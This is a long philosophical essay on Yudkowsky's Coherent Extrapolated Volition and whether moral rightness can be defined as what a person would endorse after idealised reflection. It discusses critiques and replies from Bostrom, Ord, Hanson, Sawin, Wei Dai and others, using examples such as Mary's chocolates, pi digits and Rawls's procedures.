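Yudkowsky argues for CEV on the grounds that people could accept it even if they disagree about morality. He compares them to two physicists who disagree about the mass of the electron. Each would object if the other programmed an AI with the wrong figure, but both could accept an AI that worked out the answer from the evidence. The physicists are asking the same question, though, and two people who disagree about morality might not be. Yudkowsky replies that neither of them could convince other people that the AI should follow one person's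 volition, so they might as well settle on everyone's.

He admits that this could go badly, for example if 90% of people, even after reflection, would approve of creating artificial people and hurting them. In 2004 he discussed a similar case, in which 80% of people were selfish, and said that changing CEV to make it come out "right" would defeat its purpose, although the programmers could still switch it off. On the later page, he suggests letting the extrapolated volition of the project's contributors accept or reject the result. If they rejected it, the AI would try again without those parts of people's volitions that would use unchecked power with no concern for others. If they rejected the second result too, the AI would shut down.

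Elsewhere on the page, Yudkowsky separates the proposal from the moral theory less clearly. To explain why CEV would extrapolate people but not animals, he argues that if people ought to protect animals, their extrapolated volitions will decide to do so. If they don't, he says, "it wasn't right". This treats the collective result as settling what is right, which seems inconsistent with his worry about the 90%.

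CEV remained an ideal for Yudkowsky, but he recommends building an AI for limited tasks first, and perhaps CEV second. In a note added to the page in 2023, he agreed with Thomas Cederborg that one way of combining people's volitions has a serious flaw. Under this method, people bargain over the future, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and this hell would be 100 times as bad as a good future is good. For an ordinary person, the random choice is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The 1% could therefore demand nearly everything in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky rejected this method and added that humans at our present level of intelligence probably shouldn't try CEV anyway.

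### Doing what is right and doing what CEV says

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom says that nobody has to treat CEV as a moral theory. A person could support it because it would probably come close to whatever is valuable, or for reasons unrelated to ethics. He contrasts CEV with an instruction he calls *moral rightness*. Häggström explains in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) that an AI given this instruction would try to work out what is objectively right, which humans have so far failed to do, and then adopt that as its goal.

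Bostrom distinguishes between telling an AI to do what is morally right and telling it to follow CEV. The two instructions would be the same if "right" simply meant "what CEV says". A programmer who chooses moral rightness does not have to decide whose volitions to include or how much agreement to require, and the AI would do the right thing even if people's extrapolated volitions favoured something terrible. But the AI would have to understand a concept that philosophers have argued about since antiquity. There may also be no objective moral truths for it to find, in which case Bostrom suggests that it could fall back on CEV or shut down.

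The two instructions could diverge if reflection never leads people to the moral truth. They could also diverge if people's wishes don't cohere. An AI following CEV would then not act on the matter, but there might still be something it ought to do. Or people might learn what is right and still want something else.

Bostrom illustrates this last possibility by supposing that an act is right only if no other available act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. An AI that followed this principle might turn everything it could reach into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains produce pleasure inefficiently, so we would probably all die, which is presumably not what our extrapolated volitions would choose.

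To leave more room for human wishes, Bostrom considers a weaker instruction, *moral permissibility*, under which the AI would use CEV to choose among morally permissible acts. This would help if morality ruled out only a few kinds of act. But if only the best act is permissible, as in the hedonium example, CEV makes no difference to what the AI does.

Bostrom also imagines a compromise in which the AI leaves us the Milky Way and converts everything else. He is inclined to prefer this, and says that someone could do so while giving great weight to morality. Häggström disagrees, because the other galaxies are the same either way. He thinks we should compare only what happens in the Milky Way, where we might be choosing 10²⁴ flourishing beings over 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. Excusing this by pointing to all the pleasure elsewhere might be like excusing a murder because seven billion other people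 are still alive. Yet Häggström admits that he shares Bostrom's preference.

A commenter in Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 24*, 2015) was shocked by Häggström's objection and thought it would be inhuman to refuse people one galaxy after they had filled more than 99.9% of the universe with good. But even if keeping the galaxy is a minor wrong, Bostrom and Häggström would still prefer something that is, by assumption, less than right. Learning what is right would not remove their preference, because the example already supposes that they know. If enough people kept this preference after reflection, CEV would save the Milky Way and an AI following moral rightness would not.

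Grace asked the group whether an objective morality would matter if we did not care about it. One member doubted that the question made sense, because something nobody cared about would not be morality. Someone who identifies rightness with extrapolated volition could object to the Milky Way example in a similar way. If they would still want to save the galaxy after ideal reflection, then saving it is right in their sense of the word, and the example rests on a false assumption that it is not.

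This reply works only if reflection gives us what she would judge to be right, and CEV extrapolates much more than that. Yudkowsky describes people's moral thoughts as a "special case" of what it covers, alongside their wishes for things like fun and mischief. A person can want to save her own galaxy and still think she ought to give it up. If E is what she would want overall, it can differ from R even when she makes no moral mistake. If E is only what she would judge to be right, this example does not show that E and R differ, but the extrapolation procedure must then distinguish her moral judgements from her other wishes.

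## Is the identity between the two argued for or assumed?

Toby Ord suggested summarising Yudkowsky's *The Meaning of Right* as the claim that "I should X" means that I would attempt to X if I were fully informed. Ord counts having heard the best moral arguments as part of being fully informed, so his summary makes rightness depend on what we would do after idealised reflection. Yudkowsky rejected the summary and wrote *Morality as Fixed Computation* to explain why. Yet on Arbital he later identified rightness with the result of extrapolating a person's volition, which sounds very like Ord's summary. Either he changed his mind, or he had found a fault in the summary that his later theory avoids.

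### "Snow" and snow

Yudkowsky's own proposal was that "I should X" means that X answers a very long question. He gives only the beginning of the question, which covers things like protecting his people, having more fun and finding the funniest jokes. He thinks readers will have understood him when his proposal seems as different from Ord's summary as snow is from the word "snow".

Part of his complaint is about changes of mind. A woman who had taken the murder pill might still attempt murder after learning every fact and hearing every argument, and Ord's summary would then imply that she should. Ord could deal with this by saying that "I should X" means I, with the mind I actually have, would attempt X if fully informed.

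The rest of the complaint concerns what moral thoughts are about. A firefighter who wonders whether she should go back into a burning house is thinking about the people inside, not trying to predict what a better-informed version of herself would do. Adding a reference to her actual mind doesn't answer this objection.

Ord replied that he was partly glad to hear it, because he thought the view he had summarised was false. But he didn't see where Yudkowsky's question came from. He used Q_P for the question belonging to a person P, so that when P says "I should X", she means that X answers Q_P. If Q_P is whatever P would want after hearing all the best arguments, Ord said, then his summary was right after all. He also asked whether, if P's preferences change, she meant something different by "should" before the change, or was mistaken either before or after it.

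### Q_P and EV_Q_P

Yudkowsky answered that Ord might be asking what caused Q_P, how an AI would find out what it is, or what justifies it. He also added some notation of his own. Q_P is P's starting state, which includes the way she would change in response to moral arguments. EV_Q_P is the extrapolated volition that somebody constructs from that starting state. His answers for the two are similar but not quite the same:

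| | Q_P | EV_Q_P |
|---|---|---|
| What caused it? | Human evolution and the culture P inherited | The same, plus somebody's choice of how to extrapolate P's responses to arguments |
| How would an AI find it out? | By examining P's brain | By examining P within a framework that its designer has defined |
| What justifies it? | P justifies her guesses about what is good by appealing to Q_P | An appeal to Q_P |

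So EV_Q_P depends on somebody besides P. Two designers could examine the same brain and extrapolate it differently, and Yudkowsky acknowledges that he would be the one defining the framework.

He could now say that if P's preferences change in a way that Q_P or EV_Q_P provides for, she has made moral progress and still shares a "frame of moral reference" with her earlier self. He thinks we share such a frame with the ancient Greeks but not with a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. But if a hostile AI rewires P's brain, it has harmed her, and something other than "should" now directs her actions.

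Ord still wanted to know what a given person's question was, so he made up a simple case. Mary values only her own pleasure. Certain arguments would lead her to value the sum of everyone's pleasure, and no other argument would lead her to value anything else. On Ord's summary, Q_Mary would be "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" rather than "What maximises Mary's pleasure?"

Yudkowsky replied that Q_Mary includes both her present concern for her own pleasure and her responsiveness to the arguments that would change it. EV_Q_Mary might well be "What maximises the sum of pleasure?" He thought people ordinarily use "should" in a way that allows for such arguments, so if we tidy up this usage, the word "should refer to EV_Q_Mary".

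Suppose Mary has a box of chocolates that her friends would enjoy more than she would. By her present values, she should eat them all herself. If "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary, she should share them. Ord's summary also implies that she should share them, because she would try to do so if she had heard the arguments.

Ord asked whether it would matter if Mary were strongly opposed to changing her values. Yudkowsky found this question harder. Mary could object to someone drugging her into new values, because a drug is not an argument. But some religious fundamentalists may value never changing at all. Yudkowsky would still count their responses to factual arguments, and he admitted that this was his own moral judgement. A fundamentalist's EV_Q_P would therefore reflect one of Yudkowsky's values as well as her own.

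Ord also imagined a person who approves of the values she will have next year. Once she holds those, she will approve of the values she will have the year after, but she would disapprove of those later values now. This raises the question of whether two good changes have added up to a bad one. Yudkowsky called this progress, and remarked that the ancient Greeks might well be horrified by parts of our civilisation. "What she would endorse on reflection" therefore means what she would endorse at the end of the process, though she might reject it if someone showed it to her at the start.

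### Did Ord's summary come back?

Robin Hanson, the economist who ran *Overcoming Bias*, then said that Yudkowsky seemed to approve of some influences on his moral beliefs and disapprove of others, but wouldn't describe the difference in terms of an ideal, such as having heard and understood all the relevant arguments. Yudkowsky answered that he would be "perfectly willing to describe it in those terms" if he thought he could get away with it. He couldn't when designing an AI, because the word "relevant" already separates the arguments we approve of from the ones we don't, and somebody would have to specify exactly what the idealised person hears and how.

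He added that the specification can't depend on its own result. If EV_Q_P were defined as whatever EV_Q_P determines it should be, the computation would either never finish or accept any answer, as the odd calculator does.

Yudkowsky's objection about snow, in the essay, was that Ord's summary was about the wrong thing, but here he objects that it is too vague to program. Ord could accept that, since he had already said that the idea could be made precise in many ways and that choosing one was Yudkowsky's job. So the summary seems acceptable again as a guide to what Mary should do.

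Ord's summary, however, is about what a person would *attempt*, and people don't always attempt what they think is right. Hanson had raised this point in a comment on *The Meaning of Right*, where Yudkowsky spoke of the arguments that would "sway" us. If Yudkowsky meant arguments that would sway us to act, then morality is just what we would want after thinking everything through. If he meant arguments that would only get us to agree that an act is moral, he still had to explain what we would be agreeing to.

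Yudkowsky replied that we need a separate word for the social part of our values, which we expect others to share to some extent, and that this part doesn't always outweigh the rest. So a fully informed Mary might judge that she should share the chocolates but eat them herself anyway. We could repair Ord's summary by replacing "would attempt" with "would judge to be right", but then we face Hanson's question again, because if sharing is right because Mary would judge it right, it is unclear what she is judging.

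She could be judging that sharing produces the most pleasure. The philosopher Richard Chappell describes this other difference in more general terms in *All of RichardChappell's Comments + Replies*. He separates what a concept refers to from whatever determines that it refers to that thing. As he understands Yudkowsky, our idealised desires determine what "right" refers to, but the word refers to the content of those desires, which are not usually about desires. Yudkowsky replied in 2012 that he does not intend his moral statements to be about language or about human brains and desires.

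In Mary's case, this gives us two explanations. Sharing the chocolates is right because it produces more pleasure, and total pleasure is the standard because Mary would settle on it after reflection. Ord's summary leaves out the first and derives what Mary should do directly from her reflection. If Chappell has understood the view correctly, R and E can agree about every act, and E can explain which function R is, without an act being right because Mary would endorse it.

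All this assumes that "should" refers to EV_Q_Mary. Yudkowsky's reason is that we ordinarily allow for arguments we haven't heard. People say things like "I thought I should, but I was wrong", so the word must refer to something beyond our present values. It doesn't follow that it refers to the values we would hold after hearing those arguments. Some of his readers made the same jump. One commenter on *The Meaning of Right*, wondering how to approximate the rightness function, called coherent extrapolated volition the "next obvious answer" without arguing for it.

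### Five steps

Yudkowsky did offer an argument on Arbital, which starts with what people tend to believe about rightness before they study any philosophy. They think that dividing a pie unevenly can be unfair even if nobody who gets a slice notices, and that we can learn more about what is right. They are also fairly confident about some of the things that are good. Frankena's list, which Yudkowsky borrows from moral philosophy, includes life, health, pleasure and happiness. Some of the list might be wrong, but we don't seriously suspect that the correct list contains only paperclips.

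He then asks what sort of thing could fit these beliefs. He doesn't number his steps, but they come to roughly this:

1. Moral judgements can be mistaken.
2. Changing a person's mind does not change what is right.
3. There is no irreducible property of rightness.
4. A logical function, like the one that counts apples, has the features that rightness needs.
5. The function that "right" stands for is the result of extrapolating our present way of making decisions.

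The first step rules out the idea that an act is right whenever we think it is, but leaves open what a mistaken judgement gets wrong. Our belief that learning and thinking tend to improve our moral judgements does not show that extrapolation defines rightness either. Recounting a pile of apples carefully tends to improve our count, but the number of apples is not defined by what we would say after recounting.

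Because Yudkowsky ties rightness to the mind a person actually has, extrapolated volition is compatible with the second step, which would otherwise be a problem for it. But any function that ignores the person's mind is also compatible with that step.

To defend the third step, Yudkowsky compares an irreducible property of rightness to a tiny tag attached to an act, like a label in a computer file. He says that no such tags exist, and that our brains couldn't detect them if they did. It is also unclear why we would care about them, or how we could have evolved to. And swapping the tags shouldn't make it good to murder a child.

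These are good reasons not to believe in detachable tags, but philosophers who think rightness is irreducible can deny that it is detachable. They usually hold that two acts can't differ in rightness unless they also differ in some other way, so nobody could swap the tags and leave everything else unchanged. Chappell also doubts that we should expect normative properties to have causes and effects as atoms do, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect this of numbers. A reductionist will accept the third step anyway, but this argument is unlikely to persuade anyone else.

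Yudkowsky supports the fourth step best, using the example of six apples on a table. If humans had come to count differently, our brains might have computed a different function, but there would still be six apples on the table. Someone deeply confused about arithmetic could still be sure that the number of apples was not a paperclip. The comparison helps explain how we can be unsure what goodness is and still be sure that it isn't a matter of maximising paperclips.

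Yudkowsky's 2012 essay *By Which It May Be Judged* gives a moral example in which three people find a pie at the same moment on land that nobody owns. Zaire wants all of it, Yancy thinks a third each is fair, and Xannon thinks a fair division would take equal account of everyone's ideas about fairness. Yudkowsky agrees with Yancy. With no other differences between the three, fairness reduces to dividing by three, which is a logical function that we can apply to a physical pie.

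But Xannon has a logical function too. Suppose Zaire claims that it would be fair for him to have the whole pie, and we average his division with Yancy's. Zaire gets two-thirds, and the others get a sixth each. Anyone could miscalculate this average, and calculating it requires no irreducible property of fairness. Xannon's function differs from Yancy's because it takes people's opinions as inputs. Knowing that fairness is a logical function doesn't help us choose between the two.

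The first four steps also don't identify the function that "right" stands for. Suppose two functions both assign value to everything on Frankena's list, but one gives an animal's pain as much weight as a person's and the other gives it half as much. We could make mistakes about the output of either, no pill would change either, and both are logical functions. They give different outputs for some acts, so at least one of them sometimes differs from what you would endorse on reflection. To establish the fifth step, the first four would have to rule that function out, and they don't.

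A commenter on *The Meaning of Right* made a similar point with a more extreme example. He invented a function that rewards submission to God and the conquest of heathens, and asked how we should decide which function to follow. He thought Yudkowsky had replaced the problem of deciding which acts are right with the equivalent problem of choosing a function. Frankena's list may help us decide about the commenter's function, but it doesn't help us choose between the two weights for animal pain.

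On Arbital, Yudkowsky concludes from the example of the apples that rightness could be the output of "some much bigger and more complicated logical function". In the next paragraph, he describes "this function" as starting with everything we currently value, then taking account of the arguments that might change our minds and the conditions we would endorse for telling valid arguments from things that merely change our minds, such as a pattern of rotating spirals that hacks the brain. He has moved from the claim that rightness could be the output of some logical function to the claim that this function is the one that extrapolates our values. The example of the apples can't justify that step, since counting apples doesn't involve arguments that might change our values.

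### Counting grains of sand

The beach example might supply that reason. In it, a superintelligence tells you how many grains of sand your brain would believe are on the beach if it knew everything the superintelligence knows, and so you learn the true number.

Suppose the beach has 8 billion grains of sand and the superintelligence knows this. If your brain represented everything the superintelligence knows, it would already contain the answer. Now suppose you ask what you would think was right if you knew everything the superintelligence knows. If the superintelligence knows what is right, you will get a correct answer, but it could have told you that without consulting your brain. If it knows only non-moral facts, your brain has to work out what is right from them, and the beach example gives us no reason to think your brain will do this correctly.

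Yudkowsky may have something else in mind, since he says that your brain is trying to carry out a counting procedure and sometimes makes errors. Perhaps the idealised brain carries out the same procedure without errors. But we would have to know what counts as an error. A man might always have counted heart-shaped grains twice and see nothing wrong with it. If a thousand of the 8 billion grains are heart-shaped, he will get 8,000,001,000 however fast he thinks.

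We can say he has miscounted because we can explain counting without mentioning him. We could guarantee that his idealised self gets the right number by requiring it to count correctly, but this is the perfect adder again. If extrapolation corrects every moral error by definition, the fifth step is true but does not explain what rightness is.

Yudkowsky's practical advice doesn't depend on the fifth step. He says that if a trustworthy AI told you that, after thinking about it for a while, you would not want to eat cows, you would have learned something about whether eating them is right. That seems reasonable, and the beach example supports it, because someone who knows more and thinks more carefully is usually a better guide. The advice would be just as reasonable if your reflection only tracked what is right.

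### Is it true by definition?

If the fifth step is true because of what "right" means, Yudkowsky might not need an argument from apples or sand. He calls the two "analytically identical", but he classes his theory as closer to synthetic reductionism because nobody could work out their own extrapolated volition just by thinking about the word "right".

This seems to be the wrong reason for calling the theory synthetic. We need a census to find out how many widows live in Oslo, but the definition of "widow" as a woman whose spouse has died and who has not remarried is still analytic. Similarly, if "right" means "what my extrapolated volition would favour", the theory is analytic even if no computer could ever complete the extrapolation.

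The two descriptions can be made consistent. "Right is whatever results from extrapolating my actual mind" could be analytic, while "right is this particular function", with the function written out in full, could be something we could only learn by studying the speaker's mind, much as we had to discover that water is H2O. But the fifth step is the first of these claims, so Yudkowsky still needs to show that it follows from the meaning of "right".

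He comes closest to this when he replies to Moore's open question argument on Arbital. He allows that "Is extrapolated volition good?" seems an open question, since a person might have to consider many arguments before seeing that the two are identical. He does not repeat his 2008 comparison with 4 = 4 there.

This is a fair reply to Moore, because many things that are true by definition are hard to see. Few people can tell at a glance that 1,957 is 19 × 103, but anyone who understands the numbers has to accept each step of the multiplication. We would need a similar series of steps to get from "right" to "the result of extrapolating my mind", and the animal-pain example suggests that a person could understand the word "right" well and still reject the last step.

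Yudkowsky goes on to say that people don't start out explicitly committed to a metaethical theory. Their brains just compute a feeling of rightness about certain acts and sometimes revise it. He wants to make the best sense he can of this confused starting point. That is a sensible aim, but it makes the fifth step look more like a proposal for how to use the word "right" than a discovery about what the word already means. He had told Ord much the same thing, that "should" *should* refer to EV_Q_Mary. Once we have accepted the proposal, the identity may be analytic, but we can't use its being analytic to argue for accepting the proposal.

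### Rescuing "should"

Yudkowsky says more about this kind of proposal in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*. Suppose our species valued warmth for its own sake, and physicists then told us that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. We might despair, because imagining moving particles doesn't give us a warm feeling. Or we might decide that warmth was made of moving particles all along and go on valuing it. Yudkowsky recommends the second response. He thinks that if something we care about turns out to consist of something else, by default we should feel the same way about what it consists of.

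Yudkowsky presents this rule as a claim about how we *should* respond, not as a finding about the world. He compares three people. One is confused about whether to go on valuing warmth, another has stopped caring about it, and the third values the motion of particles. The last two are both consistent, so the confused person can't choose between their positions by trying to be consistent. Yudkowsky appeals instead to her sense that it would be silly to end up caring about nothing.

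The same reasoning is supposed to rescue rightness, and he admits that here he is using the word "should" to argue for a theory of "should". He says we could call this circular, but could equally well call it self-consistent. A confused person can use her rough idea of "should" to decide on a clearer one, and then check that her decision was also right by the clearer one. It is hard to see how anyone could do better. But the theory that right acts are the ones God commands would also pass this check, provided God commanded her to believe it.

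The rescue is more useful against despair than as support for the fifth step. The claim that heat is the motion of particles is separate from the advice to go on valuing heat. Physicists had good evidence for the claim, because moving particles can do what heat does. For instance, fast-moving molecules can melt ice by breaking the bonds that hold it together. Yudkowsky's rule supplies only the advice. Applied to rightness, the rule is to go on caring about it once we have found out what it consists of, but the fifth step is a claim about what it consists of.

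Sometimes nothing in the world matches our old idea exactly, and we have to choose what to keep. Yudkowsky imagines Alice, who believes strongly in private property and begins to worry when she realises that property is made of atoms, some of which she keeps exchanging with the air. She could keep her theory and say that people can own atoms. Or she could work out a new theory from the feelings behind it, such as the feeling that people deserve rewards for their efforts, and might then reach different conclusions about taxation.

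Yudkowsky thinks it might be reasonable for a superintelligence to extrapolate Alice in either way, or to keep only the theories she did not reach by fragile reasoning. So even if we accept that rightness is the result of extrapolating Alice's mind, there are at least three candidates for that result, and the rescue does not settle which of them "right" refers to.

Because no argument would move a paperclip maximiser, Yudkowsky also gives up the common belief that a valid moral argument ought to persuade anyone who understands it. He adds on Arbital that the machine's indifference is not evidence about what is right.

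A critic could ask why Yudkowsky stops there. The fifth step implies that if an act is right, in my sense, I would see this after enough reflection. This is a more modest version of the belief he has just given up. If a valid argument can fail to move a perfectly informed machine, perhaps it can also fail to move a perfectly informed person. He would presumably answer that my question differs from the machine's, and that my mind determines what my question is. That may be true, but he would need to argue for it separately.

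### What else could "right" stand for?

A reductionist can give an argument for the identity. If the only facts are physical, psychological and logical, there are endlessly many functions, including one that counts paperclips and one that adds up pleasure, and nothing in physics or logic singles out any of them. So if Mary's word "right" stands for one of these functions, something about Mary, or about how she came to use the word, must explain why it stands for that one.

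Mary's present opinions can't fully explain what she means by "right", because then she could never be mistaken. But she also has ways of correcting them. She changes her mind when she learns she had the facts wrong, and certain arguments would lead her to care about other people. Suppose she has made every correction of this kind, and somebody tells her she is still wrong. She can ask what makes her wrong. If the answer would change her mind, she hasn't finished reflecting. If it would never change her mind, however well she understood it, it seems to be part of somebody else's standard and to have nothing to do with what she means by "right".

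Several of Yudkowsky's remarks point towards this argument, though he doesn't set it out this way. In *The Meaning of Right*, he imagines a great light in the sky announcing that pain is better than happiness, and says that it would still be your own decision whether to follow it. In his account of the rescue on Arbital, he says that ideally the best justification for extrapolated volition is that "we know of no better candidate" for the theory we would reach if we thought for even longer.

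This is the best case for the fifth step, because it explains why reflection is relevant to what "right" stands for. But it works by eliminating the alternatives, and a reductionist could accept some of them. Mary learned the word from other people, so its meaning might depend on how they use it. Or "right" might stand for whatever function makes the best overall sense of the judgements she already makes. The man on the beach could be trying to count even if he would never stop counting heart-shaped grains twice, because ordinary counting fits almost everything he does and is much simpler than a rule with an exception for hearts. If morality is similar, a person's reflection could end in a mistake.

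Another possibility is that "right" refers to nothing. Yudkowsky replies that we would be foolish to stop caring about the things we call right. We probably would be, but someone could keep caring about them and still think that the word refers to nothing.

Even if the argument succeeds, it may establish less than Yudkowsky needs. It would show that Mary's reflection determines which function her word "right" stands for, but as Chappell's distinction allows, that function could still be about pleasure and not refer to her reflection.

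Ord stipulated that no argument would lead Mary to value anything beyond the sum of pleasure. Suppose she could add slightly to that sum by making one man miserable for the amusement of a large crowd. Many of us would say this is unfair to him, but she would understand the objection perfectly and remain unmoved. If the fifth step is true, she is not mistaken about what is right in her sense of the word. A reductionist who thinks she is mistaken has to explain what makes her so, and can't do that by pointing to anything that would persuade her.

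## Is a procedure for finding out what is right the same as what is right?

If Mary could finish reflecting and still be wrong about the man and the crowd, reflection would only be her way of finding out what is right, and it would have failed. Some of Yudkowsky's readers thought this is all reflection ever is. In their view, he had described a good way of answering moral questions and mistaken it for what the questions mean.

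### Bob and the water

Will Sawin (2011) raised the objection on LessWrong in *A Defense of Naive Metaethics*, while arguing with another contributor, Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser had said that he quickly lost interest in "ought" claims that weren't about the world as it is. Sawin thought that "I ought to do X" is meaningful, but that it doesn't mean "I think I ought to do X" or "I would think I ought to do X if I were smarter".

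Sawin imagines an AI that wants to know what Bob means by "water". It could ask Bob about various samples, but Bob might mix up his words or hallucinate. So the AI first gives him as much time, intelligence and equipment as he wants. Sawin grants that something is water, in Bob's language, if and only if Bob would decide that it is water once he had all those resources, but denies that this is the definition of water.

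Suppose Bob defined water as whatever he would decide is water if he had more resources. To find out whether a glass of clear liquid is water, he has to work out what he would decide with those resources. The Bob with more resources has a laboratory, but he uses the same definition, so he tries to work out what he would decide with more resources still. None of these Bobs ever tests the liquid. They could all say it is water or all say it isn't, and either answer would fit the definition.

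Real people avoid this because they have other ways of deciding, such as tasting the liquid or analysing its molecules. Sawin concludes that "This is water" is a claim about the liquid and has nothing to do with Bob's head. He thinks it is obvious how to extend this to morality.

Yudkowsky can accept part of the argument, since he noticed a similar regress in 2004. A person can't use "what I would endorse on reflection" as her only test while she is reflecting, but it doesn't follow that something other than her endorsement makes an act right.

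According to *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004), a set of lecture notes on the philosopher Crispin Wright, whether a joke is funny perhaps depends on whether we would laugh at it in certain circumstances. That would make humor what philosophers call a *response-dependent* concept. This doesn't lead to a regress, because you can laugh at a joke without first deciding whether it is funny.

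Reflective endorsement could work in the same way if endorsing an act were more like laughing than like judging. If Mary endorses an act just by wanting someone to do it, she needs no prior idea of rightness. But we lose the difference between what she wants on reflection and what she thinks is right, which we needed to describe somebody who would save the Milky Way for humans while believing that she shouldn't. If she endorses an act by judging it to be right, we keep that difference, but we still have to say what her judgment is about. A defender of the reflective account therefore needs a response between wanting and judging, perhaps an impartial approval that doesn't already involve the thought that the act is right.

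### The trillionth digit of pi

Wei Dai, another LessWrong regular, made a similar objection in the comments under Sawin's post. He asked whether he should value the lives of random strangers for their own sake. As he understood Yudkowsky, this question meant "Does my CEV think I should?" Dai replied that extrapolation might be a practical way to answer the question without being what the question means.

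He illustrated this with a procedure he called Coherent Extrapolated Pi Estimation. It works out what people would say the trillionth digit of pi was if they knew more and had longer to think. They would probably agree, and probably be right. But when we ask for the trillionth digit of pi, we aren't asking what this procedure would return.

We can define a digit of pi without mentioning anyone's opinion. Pi is the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter. We can find its fourth digit after the decimal point by multiplying pi by 10⁴, which gives 31,415.9…, and taking the last digit before the decimal point, which is 5. The same method defines the trillionth digit, though it would take much longer to carry out. If the extrapolated people all made the same mistake, they would all be wrong about the digit this method defines.

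This is a good answer to anyone who thinks "right" must mean "what I would endorse on reflection" because reflection is the best way to find out what is right. A religious believer might decide every moral question by consulting scripture, and Muehlhauser accepted that her sentence "Murder is wrong" could mean that Yahweh forbids murder. Wei Dai denied that it would mean this, even if she believes that murder is wrong because Yahweh forbids it. Wei Dai seems right, since she could lose her faith and still think murder is wrong without feeling that she had changed the subject.

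Wei Dai's other example makes a mistake in the procedure easier to picture. He is in a restaurant, too tired to think, and asks a companion who knows his tastes what he should order. Suppose he would rate the soup 6 out of 10, and the fish 9 if it is fresh and 2 if it isn't. The fish has a 60% chance of being fresh, so its average score is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.2, slightly better than the soup's. But his companion miscalculates this as 5.2 and says, "You should order the soup."

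The companion's statement is false. If he had meant only that the soup came out best in his own calculation, it would have been true. Wei Dai concluded that the recommendation must be about which dish really has the highest average, even though what he learns from it is how his companion's calculation came out.

About two weeks later, he decided that this analysis was "not very good". He had not separated what a sentence means from what a listener can infer from it. If Alice tells Bob that he should wear his rainboots, Bob can infer that there are puddles outside, but her sentence doesn't mean that there are puddles. Perhaps "You should order the fish" doesn't mean anything about averages either. These doubts apply to his claim to have reduced "should" to mathematics, but not to his point about the error. If the companion got his sums wrong, his advice is still bad.

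The recommendation depends on a mind, because it would be different if Wei Dai hated fish. But it doesn't depend on what his companion, or anybody else, concludes about his tastes. So a critic can deny that rightness is the output of a procedure and still accept that it has something to do with what people value.

### Cakes, trials and card games

For both pi and the restaurant, we have a standard for checking the procedure. The political philosopher John Rawls used three examples in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to explain how procedures differ in this respect.

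Friends who want to divide a cake equally can ask one of them to cut it and take the last slice. If she wants as much cake as she can get, and is good at cutting, she will make the slices equal. A criminal trial also has a standard, which is that the court should convict the defendant only if he committed the crime. But no rules of evidence can guarantee that the court will meet this standard, and juries sometimes convict innocent people.

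Gambling is different because there is no fact beforehand about who ought to end up with the money. Suppose five people each put £10 into a pot and play cards until one of them has all £50. If they all chose to play and nobody cheated, it is fair for the winner to keep the money, and nobody can object that the game gave the wrong result.

| Procedure | Is there a standard apart from the procedure? | Can a properly run procedure give the wrong result? |
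|---|---|---|
| Dividing a cake | Yes, equal slices | No |
| Criminal trial | Yes, whether he committed the crime | Yes |
| Fair gamble | No | No |

The dispute between Yudkowsky and his critics is about whether morality has a standard apart from reflection. Proving that ideal reflection never gives the wrong answer wouldn't settle it, because the cake-cutting procedure never gives the wrong answer either, and we can still check the slices with a ruler. Reflection tracks what is right if morality is like the cake or the trial, but constitutes what is right if morality is like the card game.

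Sawin and Wei Dai chose examples that clearly have a standard separate from the procedure. These examples show that a procedure can be perfectly reliable without being what we are asking about. But they can't show that morality is like water or pi, and someone who thinks it is more like the card game has no reason to change her mind.

She does face a difficulty that Rawls pointed out: a gamble makes a result fair only if it takes place. A thief can't justify keeping £50 by saying that he might have won it at cards. But idealised reflection never takes place, since nobody has heard every argument and no computer has extrapolated anyone's volition.

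Part of the trouble with the thief is that there is no fact about who would have won a game that nobody played. An extrapolation procedure might have a definite result even if nobody runs it, as a computer program does, if someone has fully specified the procedure and Mary's starting state of mind. But the card players also agreed to accept the result of their game, and Mary hasn't agreed to accept the result of a computation she has never heard of.

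It is also easy to explain why a jury should hear all the evidence, since that makes it more likely to reach the truth about the defendant. It is less obvious why Mary's opinions should count for more after she has heard every argument if there is no separate truth for her to reach. The philosopher David Enoch has pressed this challenge.

### Wright's test

Crispin Wright proposed a test for whether our best opinions track the facts about some subject or determine them. We write down an equivalence of this form:

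*p if and only if anyone in conditions C would believe that p.*

For example, a tomato is red if and only if anyone who saw it in good conditions would believe that it was red. This equivalence alone doesn't show which side depends on the other. *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* explains two requirements that the equivalence must meet before we can conclude that our opinions determine the facts.

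One requirement is that we can describe conditions C in detail without assuming the facts that our opinions are supposed to determine. Wright thinks we can do this for colours. An observer judging whether a tomato is red should, among other things, have it in plain view, pay attention, and have no doubts about the viewing conditions. We can describe good lighting without saying which things are red.

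He thinks we can't do the same for shapes. To judge whether something is pear-shaped, you need to see it from several sides, which takes time. Your judgement will be reliable only if the object doesn't change shape while you walk around it, so the conditions must include this. But then we have assumed that the object has a shape whatever anyone thinks about it.

This requirement also rules out saying that C is "whatever it takes to get the answer right". Every subject would pass under that condition, even arithmetic, because a perfect adder is right by definition.

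The other requirement is that we can know the equivalence *a priori*, that is, without investigating the world. If we had to discover by observation that careful judges are always right about something, we could imagine finding that they were sometimes wrong, so the facts would seem to be independent of their judgements. But if anyone who understands the concept can see that careful judges couldn't be wrong, this needs explaining. Wright's explanation is that their judgements help to determine which things fall under the concept.

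If the Arbital claim that "right" and extrapolated volition are analytically identical is true, it meets this second requirement. But Wright's equivalence covers *anyone* in the right conditions, and Yudkowsky allows that two people could reach different answers on reflection. We would therefore have to apply the test to one person at a time. An act is right, in Mary's sense, if and only if Mary would judge it right after idealised reflection.

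The result depends on how we describe idealised reflection. We can say that Mary knows all the non-moral facts, never contradicts herself and has unlimited time, without assuming that anything is right or wrong. But suppose she still wouldn't care about the man suffering in front of the crowd. We could add that she must be sensitive to unfairness, but then we would be using a moral standard to choose the conditions, just as we used facts about shape to choose the conditions for judging pears. Otherwise, we have to accept whatever she concludes. Wright doubted that moral judgements would pass, because whether someone is a suitable judge of a moral question is partly a moral question.

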